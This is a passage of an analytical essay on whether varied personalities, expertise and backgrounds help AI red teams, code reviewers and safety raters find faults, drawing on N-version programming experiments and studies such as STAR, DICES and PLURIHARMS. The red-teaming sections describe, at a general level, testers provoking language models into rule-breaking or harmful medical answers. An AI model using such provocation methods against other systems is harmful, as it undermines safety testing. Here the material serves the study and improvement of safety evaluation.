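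Real reviewers may do better than students choosing imaginary pilots, since they can consult their documents and adjourn the meeting to run another test. But they also have deadlines and careers, which could make them less willing to delay a launch. Written notes would help here too, because a timid reviewer's finding would reach the committee even if she never raised it in the meeting.

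## Finding faults: programmers, code reviewers and red teams

A red team needs only one tester to find a fault, whereas a release committee must reach a single verdict and may overrule a member who is right. Variety can therefore help a team find faults even if its members' errors don't cancel out, as long as one of them notices what the others miss.

### When one reviewer is enough

Suppose that each reviewer has a chance p of spotting a certain fault, and that n reviewers search independently. They all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

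1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is .3, one reviewer finds the fault 30% of the time and five reviewers find it 83% of the time.

The formula gives a different result when reviewers are good at finding different things. Suppose a chatbot has two equally common kinds of fault, medical errors and prejudiced remarks. Type A reviewers have a .5 chance of spotting a medical error and a .1 chance of spotting a prejudiced remark. For type B reviewers, the chances are reversed. Every reviewer therefore has the same average chance of spotting a fault, .3.

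| Team | Medical errors found | Prejudiced remarks found | All faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five type A reviewers | 97% | 41% | 69% |
| Three type A, two type B | 90% | 82% | 86% |

The mixed team finds slightly fewer medical errors but twice as many prejudiced remarks. It also exceeds the 83% that five reviewers would find if each had a .3 chance of catching any given fault.

Weak members also do less harm in a search than in a vote. If the two type B reviewers spotted only 30% of prejudiced remarks and no medical errors, the mixed team would still find 76% of all faults, compared with 69% for the five type A reviewers.

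However, the benefit depends on how much the two types differ. If type A reviewers had chances of .35 and .25 instead of .5 and .1, and type B the reverse, the uniform team would find 82% of the faults and the mixed team 83%. To justify mixing personalities on a red team, one would have to show that calm and anxious people differ greatly in what they notice, not just slightly.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

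Software engineers once hoped that programmers would make different mistakes simply because they worked separately. In N-version programming, several people each write a program to the same specification. All the programs run on the same inputs, and the system follows the majority. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two out of three programs will fail together on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used a version of this idea on its A310 airliner, where two separately written programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. The system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

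Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that they wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

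Knight and Leveson ran the 27 resulting programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. Three or more programs failed on over half of the 1,255, and eight failed together on two of them.

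Voting among separately written programs still prevented most failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of about 700 per million for a single program and 40 per million for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million.

### Why the programs failed together

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In theory this makes no difference, but because computers round numbers, it gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The students also had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

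Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for almost everyone. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility is that testing catches one person's random slips more easily than it catches a common misconception, so the faults that survive tend to be shared.

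Programs can also fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs to explain how this happens. Several programmers can mishandle the same difficult input, even if each makes a different mistake.

Some of the programmers had degrees in mathematics or computer science, while others had studied astronomy, biology or management. Their work experience ranged from none to more than ten years. Yet in the preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

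Knight and Leveson didn't measure personality, but their 27 students must have differed in temperament. Whatever variety they had was not enough to make their programs fail independently. It may still have helped somewhat, but the experiment can't show whether it did because it had no comparison group of similar people.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, that the students had followed a casual process, and that 200 tests were too few. They pointed to their own experiment, in which teams wrote six programs in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

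Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count, because programs can fail on the same input without having identical faults. They could find no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. They also argued that the UCLA specification limited the programs' diversity, because it was 64 pages long, compared with six for theirs, and dictated many of the algorithms. Their students' programs failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates.

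Knight and Leveson seem to have been right, because a larger project led by NASA reached the same conclusion. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes how programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs using a process similar to UCLA's. When researchers ran these on 921,000 inputs, the failures were again not independent. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail, because such failures are too rare to measure.

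None of this shows that N-version programming is useless, and Knight and Leveson never said it was. They studied versions of one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience. They speculated that students might make more random errors than professionals, in which case professionals' failures could be even more alike.

They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They thought this made sense because test designers may overlook the same cases as programmers. AI companies face a similar risk if their evaluators have the same training as their developers.

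### Forcing people to work differently

If chance doesn't produce enough variety, a company can try to create it. Knight and Leveson recommended learning from hardware engineers, who study how components fail together and then change the designs to prevent joint failures.

It is hard to choose a difference that matters. The UCLA teams used different programming languages, but Knight and Leveson thought the resulting programs differed mainly in superficial ways. A programmer who forgets about 180-degree angles will forget about them in any language. Assigning different methods would have been more useful. For example, one programmer could check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, and another by calculating the area of the triangle they form. The first programmer has to check for both 0 and 180 degrees, but the second only has to check whether the area is zero.

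Forced diversity can in principle do better than independence, as the mixed team of reviewers did in the example above. This happens when each method does well on the cases where the other does poorly. Combining two methods that do poorly on the same cases helps much less, even if the methods look very different.

The idea has become more practical because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that cost used to be a major obstacle, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. People have started experimenting with versions written by language models. Those written by a single model may well share even more faults than the students' programs did, so it would be sensible to ask for a different method each time.

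Red teams can give each tester a different list to work through, so that they look in different places whatever their personalities. One list could cover vulnerable users, such as children and people in a mental health crisis, and another could cover the model's abilities.

### Programmers' personalities

In pair programming, two people write code together at one computer. The best-known experiment on personality in such pairs is Hannay, Arisholm and colleagues' *Effects of Personality on Pair Programming* (2010). Its 196 professional programmers worked in 98 pairs, and all took a Big Five test.

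*Personality and Pair Programming* (Walle, 2009), a master's thesis based on the same experiment, describes its design. The researchers paid programmers from consultancies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for a full working day. Each programmer first did a task alone to measure their skill. Pairs of similar expertise then made a series of changes to a Java program, each building on the previous one. Half of the participants worked on a more complex version of the program.

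Personality predicted performance only modestly compared with expertise, task complexity and even the country where the programmers worked. Aranda's (2011) review of the paper quotes the researchers as finding "no strong indications" that personality consistently affected pairs' performance. They recommended that researchers and companies focus on expertise and task complexity instead.

In the wider experiment, according to Walle, junior programmers produced solutions 73% better in quality when they worked in pairs than alone, and 149% better on the complex version. Senior programmers did 8% worse in pairs. A company deciding whether to pair programmers should therefore pay much more attention to their experience than to their temperament.

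Walle analysed 44 audio recordings of programmers working in pairs and found that partners with different personalities communicated more than similar ones, although this depended on the trait. Most of his other predictions about personality and collaboration had no clear support. He didn't establish whether the extra talk led to better programs.

This is good evidence against a large, general effect of personality on pairs, because the participants were professionals and the researchers used a respected personality test. But the partners spent only one day together, and personality effects may take longer to appear, as they seem to in workplace teams. The pairs were also changing a program rather than looking for faults in one. More recent work has not filled this gap. *Personality-based pair programming* (2025), for example, matched mostly undergraduate programmers to roles by personality,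 but measured their motivation and not the faults they found.

### Code reviewers

In *Does Personality Matter*, Devito da Cunha and Greathead (2007) studied a task closer to a safety reviewer's work. They gave 64 second-year students at Newcastle University 282 lines of Java containing 16 bugs, along with a short manual and an example of the program's correct output. The students had about an hour to find the bugs. Harder bugs earned more points, and the best performers won prizes.

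The students also took the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular test that sorts people into types using four either-or preferences. Since most people score near the middle, a small change in their answers can move them into the opposite type. Devito da Cunha and Greathead concentrated on two of the preferences. One is between sensing (relying on concrete facts) and intuition (looking for patterns and possibilities). The other is between making decisions by thinking and by feeling. The average scores were:

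| | Thinking | Feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | 9.10 | 8.71 |
| Sensing | 6.62 | 4.27 |

Most of the advantage that Devito da Cunha and Greathead emphasised among intuitive thinkers seems to have come from intuition. Intuitive thinkers scored 9.10, compared with 6.14 for everyone else, but the intuitive students who preferred feeling did almost as well. Intuition was also the only one of the four preferences that correlated significantly with the score. In a sample of 64, a correlation must reach about .25 to be significant, so the preference accounted for at least 6% of the variation in scores. That is far from trivial, but small studies often overestimate the effects they detect.

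Devito da Cunha and Greathead noted that intuitive thinkers might have scored higher because they enjoy code review more and try harder, or because the program happened to suit them. An unmeasured mental ability could also explain both their personality type and their score. The researchers suggested teaching other reviewers how intuitive thinkers approach the task, since people can act against their usual preferences.

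Even if the result is correct, it doesn't support mixing personalities. Each student worked alone, and the analysis compared total scores, not which bugs each type found. The intuitive students' higher average could arise whether or not the sensing students found bugs that the others missed. If they did, a mixed team might be better, but otherwise the best team would consist entirely of intuitive people.

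### Who belongs on a red team?

Researchers increasingly argue that red teams should be diverse, but they usually mean diverse in expertise, culture or experience of discrimination. No study, including from 2025 and 2026, appears to have measured red-teamers' personalities and checked whether mixed teams found more or different failures.

The case for mixing expertise is the most straightforward. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 46 people formed 12 groups, each with at least one clinician and some people with a technical background. The clinicians described their work, and the groups asked four AI models the kinds of questions a well-meaning doctor might ask. In about two hours, they found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. For example, one model recommended a knee replacement for a patient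 who probably had sciatica or another condition that the operation wouldn't help.

An engineer working alone could easily have accepted that answer, so the clinicians plausibly made a difference. But every group in the workshop included a clinician, so the size of any difference is unknown. Balazadeh and colleagues also didn't count the adequate answers, and many of the failures didn't recur when they repeated the prompts two to four months later.

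Such collaboration seems to be unusual. None of the 22 red-teaming researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most red-teamers employed by companies know little about subjects such as law, history or linguistics. Adding people who know these subjects is likely to improve red-teaming more reliably than adding people with a different temperament.

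Personal experience can be a form of expertise too. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul to look for prejudice against people like themselves. They drew on discrimination they had faced to decide what to test. Many outsiders might not recognise this prejudice because they would regard it as a fair judgement of ability. However, the study had no comparison group of outsiders, and some participants found the work stressful.

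They had excluded seven applicants with symptoms such as disturbed sleep or hypervigilance, to protect people. That was a reasonable precaution, but if companies screen testers similarly, their red teams may have fewer anxious members.

### Provoking failures and recognising them

The most informative comparison of different testers is *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study in which 225 people tried to make a model break safety rules, producing 8,360 conversations. For tasks involving hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race or gender, members of the targeted group made half of the attempts and outsiders made the other half.

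Members and outsiders did not differ significantly in how often they provoked a failure, but members were more likely to recognise one. Members who rated the finished conversations judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. The gap was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Members were more likely to object to indirect references to their group and to supposedly positive stereotypes.

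A tester has to both provoke failures and recognise them, because the company will never learn of a failure that she provokes but considers harmless. The results from Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a varied team is more useful for recognising failures than for provoking them. Differences in personality might have the same effect, but the study looked at race and gender, not personality.

Other recent projects recruited widely without testing what this achieved. In *Going PLACES* (2026), people in the Global South tested image generators using their own languages and cultural ideas. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one exercise open to any adult US resident, which enrolled 457 people, and another that covered nine countries. These projects can reveal failures that an English-speaking team would miss. But because the participants differed in so many ways, they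 could have found a new kind of failure because of their language, their knowledge or just their number. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team still listed how to draw on people from many backgrounds as an open question.

Recruiting a varied team doesn't guarantee that it will search for faults in varied ways. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some workers were much more successful than others. If the 50 most active workers were alike, the other 274 would have added little variety. The researchers couldn't check whether demographic differences affected the results because they had collected the data anonymously.

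Instructions may matter as much as who is on the team. Weidinger and colleagues told each tester which rule and, where relevant, which group to focus on, and the resulting conversations covered the intended subjects fairly evenly. Two earlier exercises with more open instructions concentrated on other subjects, such as crime or passwords. The comparison is loose because the exercises also used different people and models.

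*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports a stricter test, in which AI models did the red-teaming and only the instructions changed. Across 22,500 attempts, instructions that named a risk either very broadly or very precisely led to more model failures than those in between. Instructions with examples also led to more failures, while those that defined the harm led to fewer. The test measured how often attempts succeeded, not how many different faults they exposed, and people may respond differently from AI models. Still, a company can rewrite its instructions much more easily than it can recruit new people.

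### Measuring overlap

Companies could measure how well testers complement each other by giving them all the same model, with faults the organisers already know about, and recording which faults each person finds. Suppose there are 100 faults and two testers find 40 each. If they search independently and all the faults are equally easy to find, they will have about 16 in common and find about 64 between them. If they have 35 in common, they will find only 45, so the second tester adds just 5. If they have 5 in common, they will find 75.

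The same exercise could test the effect of personality. The organisers would give the testers a Big Five questionnaire and check whether pairs with different scores found fewer of the same faults than pairs with similar scores, when both had the same expertise and instructions. They would need many testers, because the software studies suggest any effect is likely to be modest.

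## Raters with measured traits scoring harmful requests

Evidence about traits is easier to find for crowd raters than for red-teamers, because several research groups have measured raters' traits and compared their ratings of harmful material. So far, general traits explain little of the disagreement among raters, and less than beliefs about the particular material do.

### Differences between demographic groups

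For chatbots, this research began with raters' demographics. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the United States, 123 people each rated the same 350 of these conversations, whereas most projects collect only three to five ratings per item. The researchers recruited raters from several age and ethnic groups and discarded the ratings of 19 who seemed unreliable.

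*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the 350 conversations, in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user gets back. Of the 104 remaining raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white raters. Each group had only about two dozen people, but a gap of that size could easily change a verdict. If a company drew five raters from a large pool of people who answered like the Black raters, a majority would call the reply unsafe about 84% of the time, compared with about 25% for a pool who answered like the white raters.

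Across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues held other characteristics constant and found that neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of the two did. For example, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, applied the same approach to AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 images and the prompts behind them. Agreement was very low, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.24, but demographic groups differed only slightly. When a woman and a man rated how harmful they personally found an image, the woman had a 55% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 57% for Black and white raters and 50.3% for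 the youngest and oldest raters. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been between people of the same age, gender or ethnicity.

The wording of the question also mattered. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) gives average scores for the same project on a scale from 0 to 4. Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77 when asked how harmful the image was to themselves, and 1.35 and 1.15 when asked how harmful other people would find it. Asking about other people reduced the gap from 0.43 to 0.20 among the same raters.

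### Beliefs behind the ratings

Demographic groups may rate content differently because their members tend to hold different beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, examined this for social media posts. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English and five containing swearing. The raters also completed questionnaires about their attitudes.

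Raters with more racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −.51. Offensiveness ratings also correlated with the belief that hate speech does harm (.45), altruism (.38) and empathy (.29), which is probably the closest of these measures to a personality trait. A company that wanted to predict how someone would rate racist material would therefore learn more by asking about racist beliefs than about empathy.

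The effect of an attitude also depended on the material. People with traditional values rated the swearing as more offensive than others did (.25), but the anti-Black posts as less offensive (−.21), so calling them strict or lenient raters would be misleading. If a company averaged their scores over both kinds of post, their attitudes might appear to make no difference.

Later work is consistent with this. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do. Demographic information is still a useful substitute because it is much cheaper to collect.

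### One hundred people and 150 requests

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, combined demographics, psychological questionnaires and a wide range of harmful requests. They started with 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly harmful. In one example they gave the model, the mildest version asks how a lock works, a middle version asks about opening a basic lock with everyday items, and the worst asks for a quick and silent way to pick a house lock without leaving a trace. An algorithm then selected 150 requests on varied subjects, almost two thirds of them from the three middle levels, where Li and colleagues expected people to disagree.

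One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 requests. For each one, they imagined that an AI system had given a helpful and accurate answer, then scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle defined 0, and a request for help with trafficking children defined 100. Participants used their own judgement for the scores in between.

The raters also answered questions about their values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. Their answers produced 21 scores, many of which overlapped, so Li and colleagues condensed them into three factors. The first contrasts a preference for power and authority with concern for the welfare of others. The second combines empathy, imagination, knowledge of AI and concern about harm and fairness. The third contrasts tradition with pleasure and excitement.

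Only the imagination scale came from a Big Five questionnaire, and it covers part of openness. Empathy overlaps with agreeableness, but the study had no measure of conscientiousness or extraversion and no general measure of neuroticism. It therefore mainly examined values and background, along with some aspects of personality.

Li and colleagues used regression to estimate how much these characteristics affected the ratings. In simplified form, their model for traits was:

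rating = level for this request + (b₁ × trait 1) + … + (b₁₃ × trait 13) + remainder

The 13 traits were the three psychological factors and ten demographic variables, such as age, education and political affiliation. Each coefficient b shows how much the rating rises or falls with that trait. Giving each request its own level prevents the model from confusing a harmful request with a severe rater. Li and colleagues also fitted models that used features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children. The models explained these shares of the variance in ratings:

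| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and interactions among them | 6.9% |
| Features of the request | 27.3% |
| Features of the request and raters' traits | 30.7% |

People who had experienced more abuse online, or who used social media more often, tended to give higher ratings. Men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Some traits also interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on another. For instance, the second psychological factor had a stronger effect on the ratings of more educated people.

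How raters weighed content also depended on their traits, as in Sap and colleagues' study. Raters who leaned towards power and authority gave more weight than others to sexual content, but less to harm to children. These effects were tiny. The largest was 0.036 standard deviations, for a rater one standard deviation above average on a trait and a request one standard deviation above average on a feature.

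### Why traits explained so little

Li and colleagues argue that traits could not have explained much of the variation in scores, because most of it was between requests. That is partly because they deliberately included both harmless and appalling requests. In a study that used only borderline requests, traits would probably explain a larger share of the variation.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues predicted ratings from a language model's internal representation of each request's full text, and explained only 39% of the variance. They regard this as a practical upper limit for that kind of model. Unless their model missed much of the text's effect, more than half of the variation came from differences between raters, their reactions to particular requests, and chance. The 13 traits explained only a small part of this remaining variation too.

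People's ratings followed personal patterns. Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 requests and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with about 25 when given the group's average ratings instead. When given a written summary of the person's apparent values, which GPT-4.1 had inferred from the same 100 ratings, its error was about 23 points. So a company would probably learn more about a rater from her previous ratings than from a questionnaire.

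Even the figure of 2.3% may be too high. The 15,000 ratings came from only 100 raters, and the model for traits had no term for each rater's general severity. It therefore treated 150 ratings from one severe person as 150 independent pieces of evidence about people of the same age, education and politics. Thirteen meaningless variables would, on average, explain about 13% of the differences among 100 people's average ratings. If those differences made up 15% of all the variance, chance alone would account for about 2% of the total. Chance could inflate the 6.9% figure even more, because the traits behind it could be selected from dozens of combinations.

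### The effect on a panel of five

Taking the 2.3% at face value, we can estimate what a company would gain from raters with different traits. Suppose individual ratings have a total variance of 100 units, of which 2.3 come from traits. If five raters have identical traits, those traits shift all their ratings in the same direction, so averaging the ratings leaves the 2.3 units unchanged. If the company chooses five raters at random, averaging reduces the 2.3 units to a fifth, or about 0.5.

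Assume also that the requests themselves account for 39 units, leaving 61 for everything else. Taking away the 2.3 for traits leaves 58.7 units, which averaging over five people reduces to 11.7. The unwanted variance in the panel's average rating is then:

| Panel of five | From traits | From other differences and chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical traits | 2.3 | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| Chosen at random | 0.5 | 11.7 | 12.2 |
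| Chosen so that traits cancel out | 0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The random panel has 13% less unwanted variance than the uniform one. The company could get the same improvement by adding a sixth person to the uniform panel. In the variance formula for pooled judgements, identical traits produce an error correlation of only about .04.

The third row is more relevant to recruitment, because raters chosen at random already differ in their traits. Deliberately balancing those traits would reduce the variance by at most another 4%, and perfect balance is impossible with 13 traits and five people. If the true share for traits were 6.9%, a uniform panel would need about ten members to match a random panel of five, and perfect balance would improve on the random panel by about 11%.

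Shared traits matter more in large panels. With 100 raters, the other differences almost average out, but the 2.3 units from identical traits remain. The uniform panel totals about 2.9 units and the random one 0.6. A company that collects thousands of ratings from one narrow group could therefore get a very precise average that reflects the group's shared outlook.

The calculation concerns variance in ratings, which isn't the same as error, because the requests had no correct scores. If educated people gave lower ratings because they understood the requests better, a panel of only educated people might be more accurate than a mixed one. Personality also accounts for only part of the 2.3 units, since ten of the 13 variables were demographic. The estimate is also an average over many topics, so it could be much too low for a particular one. In Sap and colleagues' study, racist beliefs accounted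 for about a quarter of the variation in raters' average scores for the anti-Black posts. That share would be smaller for single ratings, because averaging over five similar posts removes some of the chance variation, but a panel of people with racist beliefs would still be a poor choice for rating racism.

### Big Five scores and attitudes in other datasets

In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) measured all of the Big Five traits in 543 people in the UK and the US, using a ten-item questionnaire. They then asked each person to label 50 comments from Instagram, Reddit and YouTube, choosing as many labels as they liked. The labels described social meaning, such as whether a comment offered support, showed trust or expressed conflict.

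The correlations between personality and labels were small. More open people were slightly more likely to see an exchange of knowledge in a comment, and more conscientious people to see support. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. The website a comment came from had the strongest effect on its labels, while gender, age and education had modest effects.

Raters disagreed often, so there was variation that personality could have explained. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.32 and 0.44 for conflict, depending on the website, and no higher than 0.06 for trust. Labelling social meaning differs from judging safety, though both involve spotting hostility. The short questionnaire would also have made any true correlation look weaker. Still, this is better evidence than Sang and Stanton's much smaller study. A large effect of personality on how people interpret comments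 would probably have shown up here.

The effects of other traits have proved hard to reproduce. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four collections of ratings of hateful, toxic or offensive comments to find which characteristics of the raters and the text predicted the ratings. Their model accounted for how severely each rater scored in general, which Li and colleagues' model for traits did not. It also shrank small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

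In two of the collections, no rater characteristic had an effect on its own. Earlier researchers had found demographic differences in one of these, a set of offensiveness ratings. Maurer and colleagues suggest that the differences may have disappeared because their analysis accounted for how severe each rater was.

Raters in the third collection were split into two groups with similar backgrounds. How much raters cared about protecting others from harm predicted their ratings in both groups. But only about half of the effects appeared in both, even though the comments and instructions were the same. A company that finds a link between a trait and safety ratings in its own data should therefore check it with new raters before using it to recruit anyone.

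In the fourth collection, Maurer and colleagues analysed three subsets with different comments and different raters. The only characteristics that predicted ratings in all three were whether the rater was happy to see the comment being rated and whether they thought the website should remove it. Someone who wants a comment removed will usually consider it toxic, so these two answers are almost another way of giving the rating and don't explain much about why people disagree.

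Maurer and colleagues used a cautious method, and dividing the data made small effects harder to detect. None of the four collections included Big Five scores. But the results make it less likely that a general measure of temperament would predict safety ratings consistently across different kinds of material.

### Sincere disagreement and carelessness

Many of these researchers object to treating disagreement among raters as noise, arguing that harm happens to particular people, who may be the first to recognise it. If most raters consider an image harmless but those who object mostly belong to the group it depicts, the disagreement shows whom the image might harm, which an average or a majority vote would hide.

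In Rastogi and colleagues' image ratings, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. This is some evidence that the differences weren't due to careless clicking, since careless people from one group wouldn't normally make the same mistakes. However, their agreement doesn't show that they were right. In Sap and colleagues' study, people with racist beliefs also disagreed with other raters in a consistent way, and few companies would want to give their view of racist posts equal weight.

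Some disagreement is due to carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues excluded about 15% of the people who rated the 350 chatbot conversations because their work was so poor. Some had worked suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label. Li and colleagues excluded 8 of their 108 participants for failing attention checks. The rater who contradicted herself 3,199 times in the earlier experiment by Aroyo and colleagues is also very unlikely to have changed her mind each time.

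Checks meant to remove careless raters can also remove sincere ones. Homan and colleagues flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, worked at an odd speed or kept repeating the same answer, then inspected each flagged rater's answers before excluding anyone. Without that inspection, a company might discard the only rater who understood why a reply was offensive.

A better test is whether raters answer consistently when they see the same item again. Cercas Curry and colleagues showed each rater three comments twice. Someone with an unusual but sincere view should give roughly the same answer both times, while someone clicking at random often won't. Repeated items can't catch someone who marks everything safe, so a company would also need a few items with obvious answers. Li and colleagues included six of these, and their raters scored the harmful ones 92 on average and the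 harmless ones 7.

Another approach is to infer the rule each rater seems to follow. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models that do this for the raters of the 350 conversations. The aim is to distinguish raters who failed to apply the instructions from those who interpreted unclear instructions differently. A company could retrain or replace the first kind of rater, but for the second it would need to rewrite the instructions.

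Personality may affect how carefully raters read more than it affects their opinions about harm. A conscientious rater is presumably more likely to read the fortieth conversation as closely as the first. That would be a reason to hire careful raters, since disagreement from a careless rater contains little information.

### Representation and accuracy

A company might recruit a varied group of raters for representation, to find out how the people who use or encounter a system would judge it, or for accuracy, to get the right answer to a question that has one. The reply about the lynching tree mainly raises a question of representation, because much of the harm lies in how people experience the reply. Whether a chatbot has recommended a lethal dose is a question of accuracy, and a representative sample of the public would be poorly suited to answer it.

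A company that recruits raters to represent its users can still miss a minority's objections if it takes a majority vote. Suppose that 10% of users belong to a minority, and that 80% of them find a reply degrading, compared with 5% of other users. In a representative sample, only 12.5% of raters would object. A random panel of five would have a majority against the reply less than 2% of the time. To discover the problem, the company would have to recruit enough people from the minority and look at their ratings separately.

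Maurer and colleagues similarly suggest having many women from different backgrounds rate comments that contain slurs against women, while collecting fewer ratings for comments that nobody disputes. This uses a varied group of raters where variety is likely to matter, but someone has to decide in advance which groups are relevant to each item.

A company that wants its raters to represent its users has little reason to select them by personality. A random sample of users will include anxious and calm people in roughly the right proportions without a questionnaire. The company would need to measure personality only if it suspected that the people who sign up for rating work differ in temperament from its users, and that this affects their ratings. The correlations found so far are small, which suggests that any correction would be minor.

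Checking raters' accuracy requires an independent standard, and varied crowds have not always matched the available ones. Aroyo and colleagues compared a crowd's majority vote on the safety of 350 chatbot conversations with labels from in-house experts, one per conversation. The two differed for 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. If the experts were right, the majority vote of more than a hundred people from varied backgrounds missed many unsafe conversations. But the experts also wrote their company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd didn't know.

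With images, experts sometimes seemed to miss problems. Rastogi and colleagues report that for about a quarter of the images, most of the experts said "safe" but the varied group of raters saw harm. The gap was widest for bias and stereotypes. This figure would be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately chose images that divided the experts. Expert labels are also not always a dependable standard, since specialists can disagree for professional reasons, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found with psychiatrists.

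The studies that measured raters' traits show how far traits affect opinions about harm, but none reported whether raters with different traits made mistakes on different items. It is therefore unclear from these studies whether mixing such raters would prevent mistakes. A company could test this by giving raters items with established answers.

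## Three psychiatrists scoring chatbot answers on mental health

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested how well experts agree by having three certified psychiatrists score chatbots' answers to people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists agreed so little that any one person's scores would be a poor basis for a safety decision, even though experts might be expected to agree more than crowd raters because they know the subject and have had similar training. The reason is unclear, but they may have held different views of what a chatbot should do or read parts of the scoring guide differently.

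### Three raters and 360 answers

The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users, based on ten ways a chatbot could do harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or encouraging someone to keep taking drugs. The users' problems ranged from mild to severe, and some users described them openly while others only hinted at them. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages.

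Jafari and colleagues picked psychiatrists with different specialities, theoretical outlooks and patients. Rater A treated children and adolescents and had four years of clinical experience. Rater B treated adults and had 13 years, while Rater C treated both and had eight. The panel was therefore professionally diverse by design, but nobody tested its members' personalities.

The three psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing what each score meant and practising on spare answers. Each then scored all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had written them. They gave scores from 1 to 5 on eight factors, two about harm and six about quality. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

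| Factor | ICC of one rater | Alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | .087 | −.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
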